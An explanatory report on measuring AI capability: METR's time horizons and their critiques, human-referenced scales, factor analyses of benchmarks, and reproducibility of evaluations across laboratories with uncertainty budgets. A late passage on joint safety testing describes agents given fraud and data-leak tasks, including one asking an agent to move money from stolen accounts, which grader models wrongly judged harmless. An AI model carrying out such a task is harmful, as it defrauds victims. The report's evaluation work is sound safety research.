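Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each AI model's ability in logits with a version of the Rasch model, then stretched and shifted the scale to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons. The fit was almost exact (R² = 0.996). METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, so it is nearly the same as a chart of ability in logits with minutes as the labels. These labels make the scale easier to understand, but they don't show whether minutes or logits measure ability in equal steps.

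Even equal ratios of human completion time are not always equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the curve has another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks that take people weeks.

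One defence of the time horizon is that employers buy labour by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them, however much its ability has changed. This is a sensible reason to care about task length, but a horizon does not measure savings directly. Suppose a job takes a contractor four hours at $100 an hour, and an AI model succeeds at it half the time for a negligible fee. If an employee can check the result in half an hour at the same rate, the average cost is $250 ($50 for checking and $200 for redoing the failures), which saves the employer $150. If checking takes two hours, the average cost is $400 and the employer saves nothing, even though the model's horizon is the same.

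### METR's own limits, and other kinds of work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up.

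The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas an employee often has to work out what a colleague wants. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. Its November update added some tasks that require judgement. METR's researchers found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

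*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. An extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's records of real research work, which would be about 12 minutes. The exact ratio is doubtful, because the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement and some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Still, METR's own findings on messy tasks would lead us to expect a much shorter horizon on real work.

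Outside software, human time is often a weaker guide to what AI finds hard. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. Time horizons grew exponentially in several of these areas, though from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. On questions about videos, task length barely predicted success. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of using ordinary computer programs, graded tasks by how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks graded hardest for people, 76% were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44% of the tasks graded easy, partly because the agents struggled to read and operate the screen. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), the difficulty of 1,676 tasks for AI correlated at only 0.42 with the time they took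 people. The definition of a time horizon therefore needs to specify the kind of task.

### How good are the human times?

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. METR's staff engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors at maintenance jobs on METR's own software. A job that takes a contractor an hour might take the person who wrote the code six minutes, so a model's horizon for that kind of work depends heavily on whom METR times.

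Many of the human completion times are estimates. METR could not obtain a usable human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are most common among the long tasks that determine the best models' horizons. METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

METR's human times also leave out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, although a typical attempt would take longer. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with several such errors included. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could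 be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. If METR gave its longest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short and the best models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data. For now, the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon, at least for software tasks like those in the set.

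### The world's population as the reference

Romero and colleagues chose the whole world as their reference instead of a few hundred professionals. They start from ADeLe's demand levels, which language models assign from written rubrics, and try to give each level a definite meaning in terms of people:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and the base, B, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. At level 3, 1 person in 10³, or 1 in 1,000, would succeed if the base is 10, compared with about 1 in 133 if the base is 5.1. ADeLe's original designers assumed a base of 10 for every ability, and Romero and colleagues set out to estimate the base for each one.

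Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the human results came from five sources. PISA, the test of 15-year-olds, supplied 64 questions, and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 10 and 14, supplied 300. ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, supplied 25 questions that many people had answered, mostly online. The UK Biobank, a long-running health study, supplied 13 reasoning questions from a two-minute test that 168,415 middle-aged and older Britons took. The last source was a set of 401 questions answered by 189 residents of Britain and the United States.

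A language model then estimated how everyone else would do. For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his stride, and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% answered correctly. The researchers gave the model the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and asked what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly. The estimate had to allow for age, schooling, health and how much adults forget after leaving school. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1, and 27 wordings of each request.

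They checked the method where they knew the answer. They gave a model the success rates of one part of a sample, such as the women or the students of one country, and asked it to predict the rates for the whole sample. The simplest alternative is to use the subgroup's rates without any adjustment:

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error with no adjustment | 6.8 percentage points | 12.9 points |
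| Average error of the five models | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points |
| Correlation with no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Correlation for the five models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR the models greatly reduced the error. On TIMSS, the correlation was lower for all five models than for the unadjusted rates, so a researcher would have ranked the questions better by using one country's results unadjusted. This comparison is slightly rough because the unadjusted figures are averages over countries, while the models' figures pool all their predictions. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret the difference as a measure of cultural distance from the models' training data. That may well be the cause,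 but a scale for the whole world also has to work in Egypt and Indonesia.

Extrapolating from a sample to the whole world has no such check, and the models' estimates differed from one another. On the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the British results by an average of 18 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 41.

### Unequal levels

Romero and colleagues converted the estimated success rates into levels and compared them with the levels from ADeLe's rubrics. The estimated bases were very different from each other, and most were far from 10:

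| Ability | Base | Success rate at level 3, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the amount of work) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |

A model at level 3 in both volume and comprehension would match a rare person in volume but an ordinary one in comprehension, so we cannot compare the two levels directly. Romero and colleagues describe the base for comprehension as about 1. If it were exactly 1, questions at every level would be equally hard for people, so a question's level would not indicate how many people could answer it.

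These bases are first estimates. Each comes from a straight line fitted to at most five points, one for each level, and depends on the language models' guesses about the world. The lines don't pass through zero, so a base shows how quickly success becomes rarer but does not by itself give the success rate at a level. On the scale for social understanding, higher-level questions came out easier, probably because there were too few of them. The results are still good evidence that one base does not fit every ability.

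Better data would not fix the weakness of ADeLe's original rule, which is that it measures rarity rather than amount. Suppose men's heights average 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. With a base of 10, a man taller than 90% of the others, at about 184 cm, would be at level 1. A man taller than 99.9%, at about 197 cm, would be at level 3. The second man is only 7% taller than the first, but his level is three times as high.

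### Which humans?

"Human level" can mean very different things on these two scales. METR's reference is a skilled outsider with time to work on the problem. Romero and colleagues include babies, people with dementia and people who never went to school in their reference group, and acknowledge that AI can meet this standard more easily than one based on healthy, educated adults. On the science test GPQA Diamond, a claim that AI has reached human level could refer to experts in the relevant field, who average about 70%, or to the world's population, most of whom would do little better than guess. Recent models score 85 to 88%.

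Romero and colleagues reply that the choice of reference matters little once it is fixed, just as it matters little that Celsius chose water. Researchers could then compare students, surgeons or AI models on the same scale. This is reasonable if the reference stays fixed, but the world's population is aging and getting more schooling, so a question that 1 person in 1,000 can answer today may be easier for the population of 2050. Watt's unit avoided this problem because it became a number that no longer depended on horses. A human-based scale could do the same by keeping the population of one year as its reference, but the estimates for that year would first have to be accurate enough to use permanently.

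### Above human level

Horsepower can measure engines far stronger than any horse because power adds up. A 200-horsepower engine can do the work of 200 horses pulling together at Watt's rate. Human abilities do not add up like this, so a human-based scale ends where no person can do the task. ADeLe's scale ends near level 10. With a base of 5.1 it would end near level 14, but no base gives a level to a task that nobody can do. The time horizon has a similar limit, since METR cannot time people on a task that nobody has completed.

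METR's scale has trouble well before that point, because people fail at long tasks too. A 50% success rate on a very long task may be better than most professionals achieve, but a fixed 50% threshold cannot show this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different horizon, the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people. This horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's.

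This horizon is also extremely sensitive to how well the people do. Suppose that, on a task of t minutes, the logarithm of the odds of success is 3 − 0.4 × log₂ t for a model and 2 − 0.3 × log₂ t for people. The two curves cross at 2¹⁰ minutes, so the horizon is about 17 hours. If slightly better people raise the 2 to 2.5, the curves cross at 2⁵ minutes, and the horizon falls to 32 minutes. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* found a similar effect in real data. The figure in its title, more than 800,000 years, is a result for Claude Opus 4.5. On the assumption that well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon was 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI would reach human level on METR's tasks moved much less, from early to late 2026.

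## Is AI capability a quantity at all?

Epoch AI's index, ADeLe's levels and METR's time horizon all rank models sensibly, but unlike horsepower, they put units on something nobody can calculate independently. People use them to ask whether progress is speeding up, or whether one release was a bigger advance than another. Those questions depend on the gaps between scores, which mean little if we can only rank capability.

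### The sceptical case

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that two inferences connect a test score to what we want to know. The first goes from the score to the thing measured, and the second from the thing measured to what we care about. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and Bob gets 4, we infer that Alice is better at answering questions of that kind, and then that she is better at mathematics. Even if both inferences are loose, Alice is probably the better mathematician, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better. The size of a difference in scores tells us the size of the difference in ability only if the relationships behind both inferences are almost as strict as physical laws.

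A better instrument strengthens only the link between the reading and the thing measured. Lewis gives the example of football, where running speed has an excellent ratio scale and faster players are better, other things being equal. The greatest players are only slightly faster than ordinary professionals, but they can be ahead by orders of magnitude in career earnings or championships. All these measures can be accurate, yet none gives the size of the gap in footballing ability.

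Lewis makes the same argument about item response theory. Even a perfect Rasch scale for AI would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and ability in the subject could be almost any increasing function of those odds. For example, the best chess engines never lose to people, so their odds of avoiding defeat are practically infinite. We might still hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making the clear mistakes people eventually make. Six months earlier, Lizka (2026) had made a related argument in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that slopes and turning points on a graph of scores mean little unless the scores have natural units.

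Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions, with evidence suited to each. Evidence on whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, includes incidents, insurance premiums, counts of software vulnerabilities and tests of hacking skill. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad for AI in general, because people already know why they should care if unemployment doubles. These measures also have problems. When Lewis wrote, AI companies' revenue was growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment was hard to see. Economic effects also depend on prices and on how quickly firms adopt a model, and they appear too late to help a developer decide whether to release it.

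The sceptical case also allows more measurement than the essay's title suggests. Lewis accepts that people can roughly rank some of the gaps between things, as well as the things themselves. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger. A scale that ranks gaps carries more information than an ordinal scale and less than an interval scale. It might be enough to show that one AI release was a much bigger advance than another.

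### The constructive case

Supporters of a common scale can reply that every scale involves some choice. Thomson had two definitions of temperature and picked the one that nearly matched existing thermometers. AI researchers could also agree on a provisional scale and improve it. As Lewis acknowledges, they have an advantage over psychologists because AI models don't get tired and testers can reset them. A person may remember a question, but a tester can put it to a fresh copy of a model a thousand times and measure the success rate directly. Researchers could therefore check conditions such as double cancellation much more precisely than they can with people.

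Repetition does not remove every error, however. Jo and Wilson point out that theories of human testing treat mistakes as random, while AI models often make systematic mistakes that depend on wording, settings or context. They add these effects to the usual formula for a test score:

score = ability + wording effect + settings effect + context effect + random error

Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time on average across all natural wordings, but 80% of the time with the benchmark's wording. A thousand runs with that wording would give a very precise estimate of the 80%. To estimate the 70%, the tester has to vary the wording, but benchmarks usually contain only one version of each question.

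*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal programme for deciding which AI properties can have a scale. Researchers start with a relation they can observe, such as "model A is at least as capable as model B", and check which conditions it meets. For a ranking, any two models must be comparable, and if A is at least as capable as B and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. An interval scale needs stronger conditions.

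Even the conditions for a ranking can fail. In this invented example, each model beats one of the others on two tests out of three:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Model C | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Model A can beat model B on most tests, while B beats C on most tests and C beats A on most tests. Averaging the scores can replace this cycle with a three-way tie, but this assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every test. Perrier suggests that capability may need several scales, or a partial ordering in which some models can't be ranked against each other.

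More radically, capability might be a list of skills. In one family of statistical models that Jo and Wilson describe, a test-taker either has or lacks each skill, and a question such as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. These models also account for slips and lucky guesses. If one AI system can only add and another can only subtract, neither has more arithmetic ability than the other, although we can still count their skills.

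Perrier also divides AI systems into five layers, because different layers need different kinds of measurement:

| Layer | Examples of what can be measured | Kind of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Voltage, energy use, heat | Ordinary instruments, traceable to the SI |
| Systems | Delay, throughput, reliability of software | Engineering tests |
| Algorithm or model | Distribution of weights, size of training updates | Direct readings whose meaning for capability is often unclear |
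| Task or behaviour | Answers, accuracy, user satisfaction | Direct scores, from which testers infer capability |
| Contextual or emergent | Cooperation between AI agents, alignment with human values | Indirect inference, as in psychometrics |

Energy use and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are already measured on ratio scales, but Perrier describes a capability score from item response theory as only a hypothetical interval scale. Perrier assumes that stable hidden attributes exist, counts consistent, predictive results as evidence for them, and calls this position methodological realism. Perrier's measurement programme is still an outline, and it does not show that any AI capability meets the conditions for an interval scale.

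### Defining the concept before the test

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of the word "capability". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should define what they want to measure before they build a test, as social scientists do with contested ideas such as democracy. Their framework has four levels, which they illustrate with the problem of measuring how much a language model's output demeans social groups:

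| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the term | Any text that demeans any social group |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that specifies what to observe | The number of times a text uses certain patterns about chosen groups, such as comparing them to animals or diseases |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures for observing it | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts |
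| Measurements | The resulting numbers | A count for each piece of output |

Separating the levels helps people find the source of a disagreement. If disabled people object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", the definition needs to change, and better annotators won't help. A software bug that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument, which can be fixed without changing the definition.

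Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, the MATH paper describes mathematical reasoning in terms of "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to research. Neither description specifies what the test should observe. If a model does well on MATH and badly on FrontierMath, we can't easily tell whether the tests measure one ability at different levels or two abilities.

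A precise definition can also produce a ratio scale. If a text is scored by counting its demeaning phrases, four phrases score twice as high as two. But calling one text twice as demeaning as another depends on the decision to give every phrase equal weight. People can agree on such a rule, as metalworkers agreed on a procedure for hardness, but they can also agree on a bad one, such as Lewis's example of defining musicianship as how fast someone can play the notes. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend checking that results correlate with measures of related things and not with measures of unrelated things. Some mathematics scores fail this check because they correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data.

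### How many dimensions?

A single capability scale also assumes that one number can describe a model reasonably well. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations between test scores. One dominant factor would support a single ranking, but it would not show that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in capability.

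Published studies find different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. A single factor fitted the data poorly, so the study added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a first component that captures about half the variation and a borderline second one. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models with high scores on it are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

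The share of variation that one component captures largely restates how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation, r, then:

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks whose average correlation was 0.79. The formula gives 81%, and Zhu's figure was 79.4%. Correlations between tests of human abilities average about 0.45 to 0.50, which would give roughly half. So the question becomes why AI scores correlate so strongly, and part of the answer is the choice of models, as an invented example shows:

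| Model | Released | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Among the four models, the better coder in any given year is the worse writer. But coding and writing scores have a correlation of 0.95 across all four, because the newer models are better at both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges this effect, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu tried to remove the effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 model configurations, the uncertainty interval for the drop included zero.

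Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead compared models from the same period on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length, but the samples are far too small to establish this. Saturation could also have produced the fall. When most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are partly noise, so they correlate weakly with anything else.

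The strength of the general factor also depends on the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability and think their general factor may look stronger as a result. Epoch AI's data included vision and agent tasks, which may be one reason its first component was smaller. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks, and treats this as a sign that the benchmarks overlap. Shared subject matter doesn't fully explain the overlap, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within categories.

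Researchers also use different rules for counting factors. Zhu's second component accounted for as much variation as 0.91 of a benchmark. In random data of the same size, the second component can account for as much as about 1.57 benchmarks, so only one factor counts under Zhu's rule. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues, using looser rules, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

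A factor too weak to pass such a rule can still carry information. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The average did better than the three factors when the prediction methods were based on decision trees, though these methods fitted the data less well overall. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. One of the best-fitting structures had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models, and several capture somewhat more.

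A strong general factor can arise without a general ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce strong correlations. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This matters for a scale because, if the contingent explanation is right, a developer could change its priorities and make the general factor a much worse guide to its next model.

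### Evidence that would favour a quantity

If capability is a quantity, different instruments should agree about the gaps between models. A high R² between two scales is weak evidence that they do, because even plain ranks, which contain no information about the size of gaps, can produce one. A straight line relating Epoch AI's index to the logarithm of METR's time horizon had an R² of 0.85 on models left out of the fit, but Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and the models' ranks, which is an R² of 0.94. A better test would take many sets of four models and check whether both scales agree on which is larger, the gap from A to B or the gap from C to D. On current evidence the agreement is partial, since the index and time horizons both show larger yearly gains after 2024 but WeirdML doesn't.

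Capability should also have stable relationships with other quantities, as temperature has with heat and work. The best candidates in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. These laws work well for a model's error in predicting the next word, but nobody has a general law that converts that error into ability at other tasks.

Hardy and colleagues tested how consistently benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of a model's size. They summarised the consistency as:

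reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

The reliability was 0.53 for ordinary scores. If a tenfold increase in size raised scores by 10 points on average, that gain would typically vary by about 9 points between benchmarks, model designs and other conditions. The reliability rose to 0.97 for the general factor inferred from individual answers. This is the most encouraging result for treating capability as a quantity, because separating general capability from the peculiarities of each benchmark made the relationship with size much more stable.

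This relationship still falls short of a law like the one for heat engines. The statistical model that produced the general factor assumed a scale with equal steps, and another scale that ranks the AI models in the same order could give a different law. The data also came from a leaderboard of openly available models. Developers of the strongest models mostly don't publish how large those models are, so outsiders can't check whether the relationship holds for them.

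The hardest requirement is that a scale predict results outside the range it was built on. Zhu's test hid one benchmark at a time, but it used the same group of models and 11 benchmarks from the same leaderboard. In a harder test, ADeLe's predictions for o1 on new benchmarks were still useful, but much weaker than on familiar tasks and far from lawlike.

Predicting the results of stronger models would be more convincing still. Researchers could fit a scale to today's models, publish the scores they expect a model 10 points higher on the scale to get on benchmarks that current models almost entirely fail, and check those predictions when such a model appears. These predictions would be hard to make now because scores near zero give little information about how hard a benchmark is. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, but we can't tell from that result alone whether the next model will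 solve half the benchmark or whether it will remain mostly unsolved for years.

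## What would make two laboratories report the same result?

Researchers can check a prediction about a future model only if whoever runs the test gets the same result the forecasters would have got. Every scale needs this agreement, whether it uses index points, demand levels or minutes of human work.

Nobody can yet tell whether laboratories agree about most models, because usually only one has published a result on a given benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a score, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' entries contained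 about 17% of them. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, since many scores came from leaderboards, which can omit settings that the tester documented elsewhere.

### Specifying the measurand

Reuel and colleagues trace the claim "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" to one testing company's result on a version called MATH-500. To reproduce the score, a laboratory would need to know both the version and how the company ran the model.

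The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on this in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software or another AI model can grade. Most of the settings it asks testers to record belong in the definition of the measurand:

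| Part of the measurand | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and numerical precision | Some providers round a model's weights to save memory, or limit how much text it can read |
| Prompt | The full wording and format | A model may misunderstand one wording and not another |
| Tools and surrounding software | What the model can use, and the version of the test code | A web search may find the answers |
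| Computing budget | Token limits and reasoning effort | More reasoning usually raises scores |
| Sampling | Temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and related settings | The same model can give different answers each time |
| Attempts | How many, and how the tester combines them | One success in ten is easier than ten in ten |
| Grading | The rule, or the grader model and its instructions | Graders can disagree about the same answer |
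| Safeguards | On or off | A refusal may count as a failure |

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because a model's output can vary with how the provider groups requests on its computers.

The rule for combining attempts can change a score dramatically. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time. Its average score on the task is 20%. Under a rule known as pass@10, the model gets credit if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and its chance of getting it is:

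1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 89%

If at least three of five attempts must succeed, the chance is 6%. A security team worried about a patient attacker should care about the 89%, and a company that wants to automate a job without supervision should care more about the 6%.

Laboratories also have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt or search for the best prompt for each. NAAIMES advises testers to grade all models in the same way, but to choose how strictly to standardise everything else based on the test's purpose. With a fixed prompt, a model may fail at something it could do if asked differently. If laboratories search for the best prompt, the result also depends on their skill and persistence, so they should agree on how much effort to spend.

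A laboratory that tries many prompts and reports the highest score tends to overestimate the model, because some prompts do well by luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends using two to five questions for early exploration and 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, then calculating the reported score from the 20 to 30% the testers have not yet looked at. On a benchmark of 200 questions, this might leave 50 for the final score. If the model answers 60% of those correctly, the standard error is about 7 points, twice what it would be with all 200. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and for a small benchmark, a laboratory might do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere.

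### How far scores move

Members of NAAIMES have tested models together to find out which settings matter. Their second joint exercise covered language models in many languages and the third covered AI agents, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which had one part on cybersecurity and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

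In the cybersecurity part, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models, labelled E and F. In each task, an agent had to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The tasks came from two sets, with 79 from Intercode and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. The three teams started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Each team then varied different settings, usually one at a time.

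They tried two prompts that told the agents to reason in steps, one of which also included an example. On Intercode, both prompts lowered both models' average scores (for this comparison, the temperature was 1.0 throughout):

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | E's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 points |
| Reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 points |
| Reasoning instructions and an example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 points |

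Chance may account for much of this variation, since a joint analysis of all the settings found no statistically significant effect from the prompt. But if the differences are real, two laboratories could agree that E is better, yet one could report a lead almost twice as large as the other's.

Temperature had a clearer effect. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's score was much less sensitive. Two other sampling settings probably explain the difference, because they restricted Model F to its more likely words and left Model E unrestricted. So if a report gives only the temperature, two models with the same value may not have been tested under the same conditions. In the fraud and leakage part, South Korea's institute found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 had no significant effect on another model.

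Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly improved Model E's score on Cybench, even though the model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failures. The agent had mostly been repeating itself. The result may not hold for stronger models, which can make better use of a large budget.

Removing the tool for running Python programs also had only a small effect on scores, because the agents found other ways to run Python. But on Intercode, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens without the tool, and Model F about 120 times as many. With a tighter token limit, removing the tool could have lowered scores sharply. Experiments that change one setting at a time can miss such combined effects.

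Some failures came from faulty tasks. The prompt for one Intercode task had the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents' virtual computer could not download a file that was available in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. With the same model and settings, a laboratory that repaired both tasks could have reported a score up to 1.8 points higher than one that did not.

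The fraud and leakage part showed how much results depend on the grader. Two other models were tested as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and both people and two grader models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The better grader disagreed with the people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, a request that the people considered malicious and the grader models considered harmless. The graders were usually more lenient than the people, but in Mandarin both graders were stricter, so no single correction would fix their results.

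Human annotators also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. In doubtful cases, some insisted on a pass or a fail, while others more often marked the task "not applicable", which removed it from the comparison with the grader models. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a further exercise on leaks during routine work, partly to investigate these inconsistencies. They designed more realistic tasks and tools for it, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*.

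The cybersecurity institutes divided the settings among themselves, which was an efficient way to find the ones that influence results. To measure how much laboratories differ, each would have to run the same test independently and publish its result, as national metrology institutes do when they take turns measuring the same resistor.

### An uncertainty budget

Once laboratories have estimates of these effects, they can combine them in an *uncertainty budget*, a list of everything that could shift a result and by how much. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, with one attempt at each. The standard error from the limited number of questions is:

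√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

Suppose also that laboratories making reasonable choices of prompt, software and grader get scores that vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add:

√(3.5² + 4²) = 5.3 points

A 95% range is then roughly 50% to 70%. With the 4 points divided among their causes, the budget might look like this (all the figures are invented):

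| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (points) | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and chance in the answers | 3.5 | 12 |
| Tools and surrounding software | 3 | 9 |
| Prompt | 2 | 4 |
| Grading | 1.4 | 2 |
| Provider's way of running the model | 1 | 1 |
| Combined | 5.3 | 28 |

The budget shows that agreeing on a setup could help more than writing more questions. Writing 600 more questions would reduce the combined figure from 5.3 to 4.4. Agreeing on a setup closely enough to halve the variation between laboratories would reduce it to 4.0 with no new questions. The calculation doesn't hold if the errors are related, as they are when a missing tool matters only under a tight token limit. In that case, the laboratories have to vary the settings in combination.

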